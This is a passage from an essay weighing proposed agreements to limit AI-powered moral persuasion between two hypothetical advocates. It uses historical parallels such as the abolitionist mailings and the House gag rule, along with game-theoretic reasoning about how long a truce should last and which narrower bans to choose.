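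A ban on all AI moral advocacy is the easiest rule to state, but someone would have to decide which claims are moral. "Fish feel pain" is a factual claim that Clara would make for moral reasons. If the ban also applied to Ann's assistant, the assistant might not be allowed to mention the four considerations that Ben's AI left out.

### Persuasion that people didn't want

A truce on persuasion can also protect an injustice. In 1835, American opponents of slavery mailed large numbers of pamphlets to Southerners, most of whom didn't want them. The following year, the House of Representatives adopted a rule to set aside petitions about slavery without discussion, and it kept some version of that rule until 1844. Many politicians hoped this would keep the peace between North and South, but enslaved people had no say in it. Animals would have no say in an agreement between Ben and Clara either.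 The Korean truce had a similar drawback. It let people in Paju sleep, but it also silenced southern loudspeakers that had carried news and pop music to North Koreans with little access to outside information.

Restraint also favours whoever is already ahead. If most people eat fish and seldom think about it, Ben can win without persuading anyone. Mutual restraint might then be worth 3.5 to him and 1.5 to Clara, while an open contest would still give them 2 each, so Clara would refuse to sign even with better detection. Sitaraman noticed the same problem in one-sided elections, where the likely winner, often an incumbent, can offer a pledge, look principled, and deprive the challenger of outside help.

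Narrower bans avoid much of this problem. Abolitionists relied on speeches, pamphlets and the testimony of people who had escaped slavery, so they could have done without machines trained on measured changes in readers' values or secret files on each reader. A rule that AI must identify itself wouldn't have exposed anonymous pamphleteers, because it reveals only that a machine wrote a message, not who sent it. A limit on contact is harder to defend, because the same limit on people would have stopped the mailings of 1835. Ben and Clara could limit private messages from AI but not public material, though that would still hurt a small movement with few human volunteers.

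They could also limit the truce to ten years so that it couldn't protect a prejudice forever, though the prejudice's victims would still have to wait. But a fixed end date weakens the promise. Clara can't retaliate after the last round, so Ben will cheat in it. Expecting this, she has no reason to refrain in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. They could avoid this by having their deposits returned only after the truce had ended and auditors had finished their work. Or they could hold a lottery each year with a 10% chance of ending the truce, so that it would last ten years on average but neither would know which year would be the last.

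A much shorter silence may be enough in some cases. Many countries forbid campaigning for only a day or slightly longer before an election. Ben and Clara could similarly agree to leave Ann alone for some months before she gives her AI an instruction she can't take back. Reformers could still reach her before then. So could Ben, but some of his influence would probably have faded by the time she decided.

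An open public forum, where anyone can make or answer an argument, would keep unwelcome views in circulation. By itself it wouldn't do enough for Clara, because people comfortable with fish farming have little reason to visit, just as few slave owners would have gone looking for the case against slavery. The agreement could therefore guarantee each side a few clearly labelled messages a year to everyone, including people who would rather not read them. If that raised the value of restraint for Clara from 1.5 to 2.5, she would do better by signing than by fighting.

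The moral progress objection seems decisive against banning all AI moral advocacy, and fairly strong against limiting contact. It has little force against the ban on training AI on measured changes in people's values, which would restrain Ben and Clara equally, whichever of them held the popular view. If they could agree on only one of the five bans, this one would probably be the best choice, even though inspectors might miss a small secret training run.
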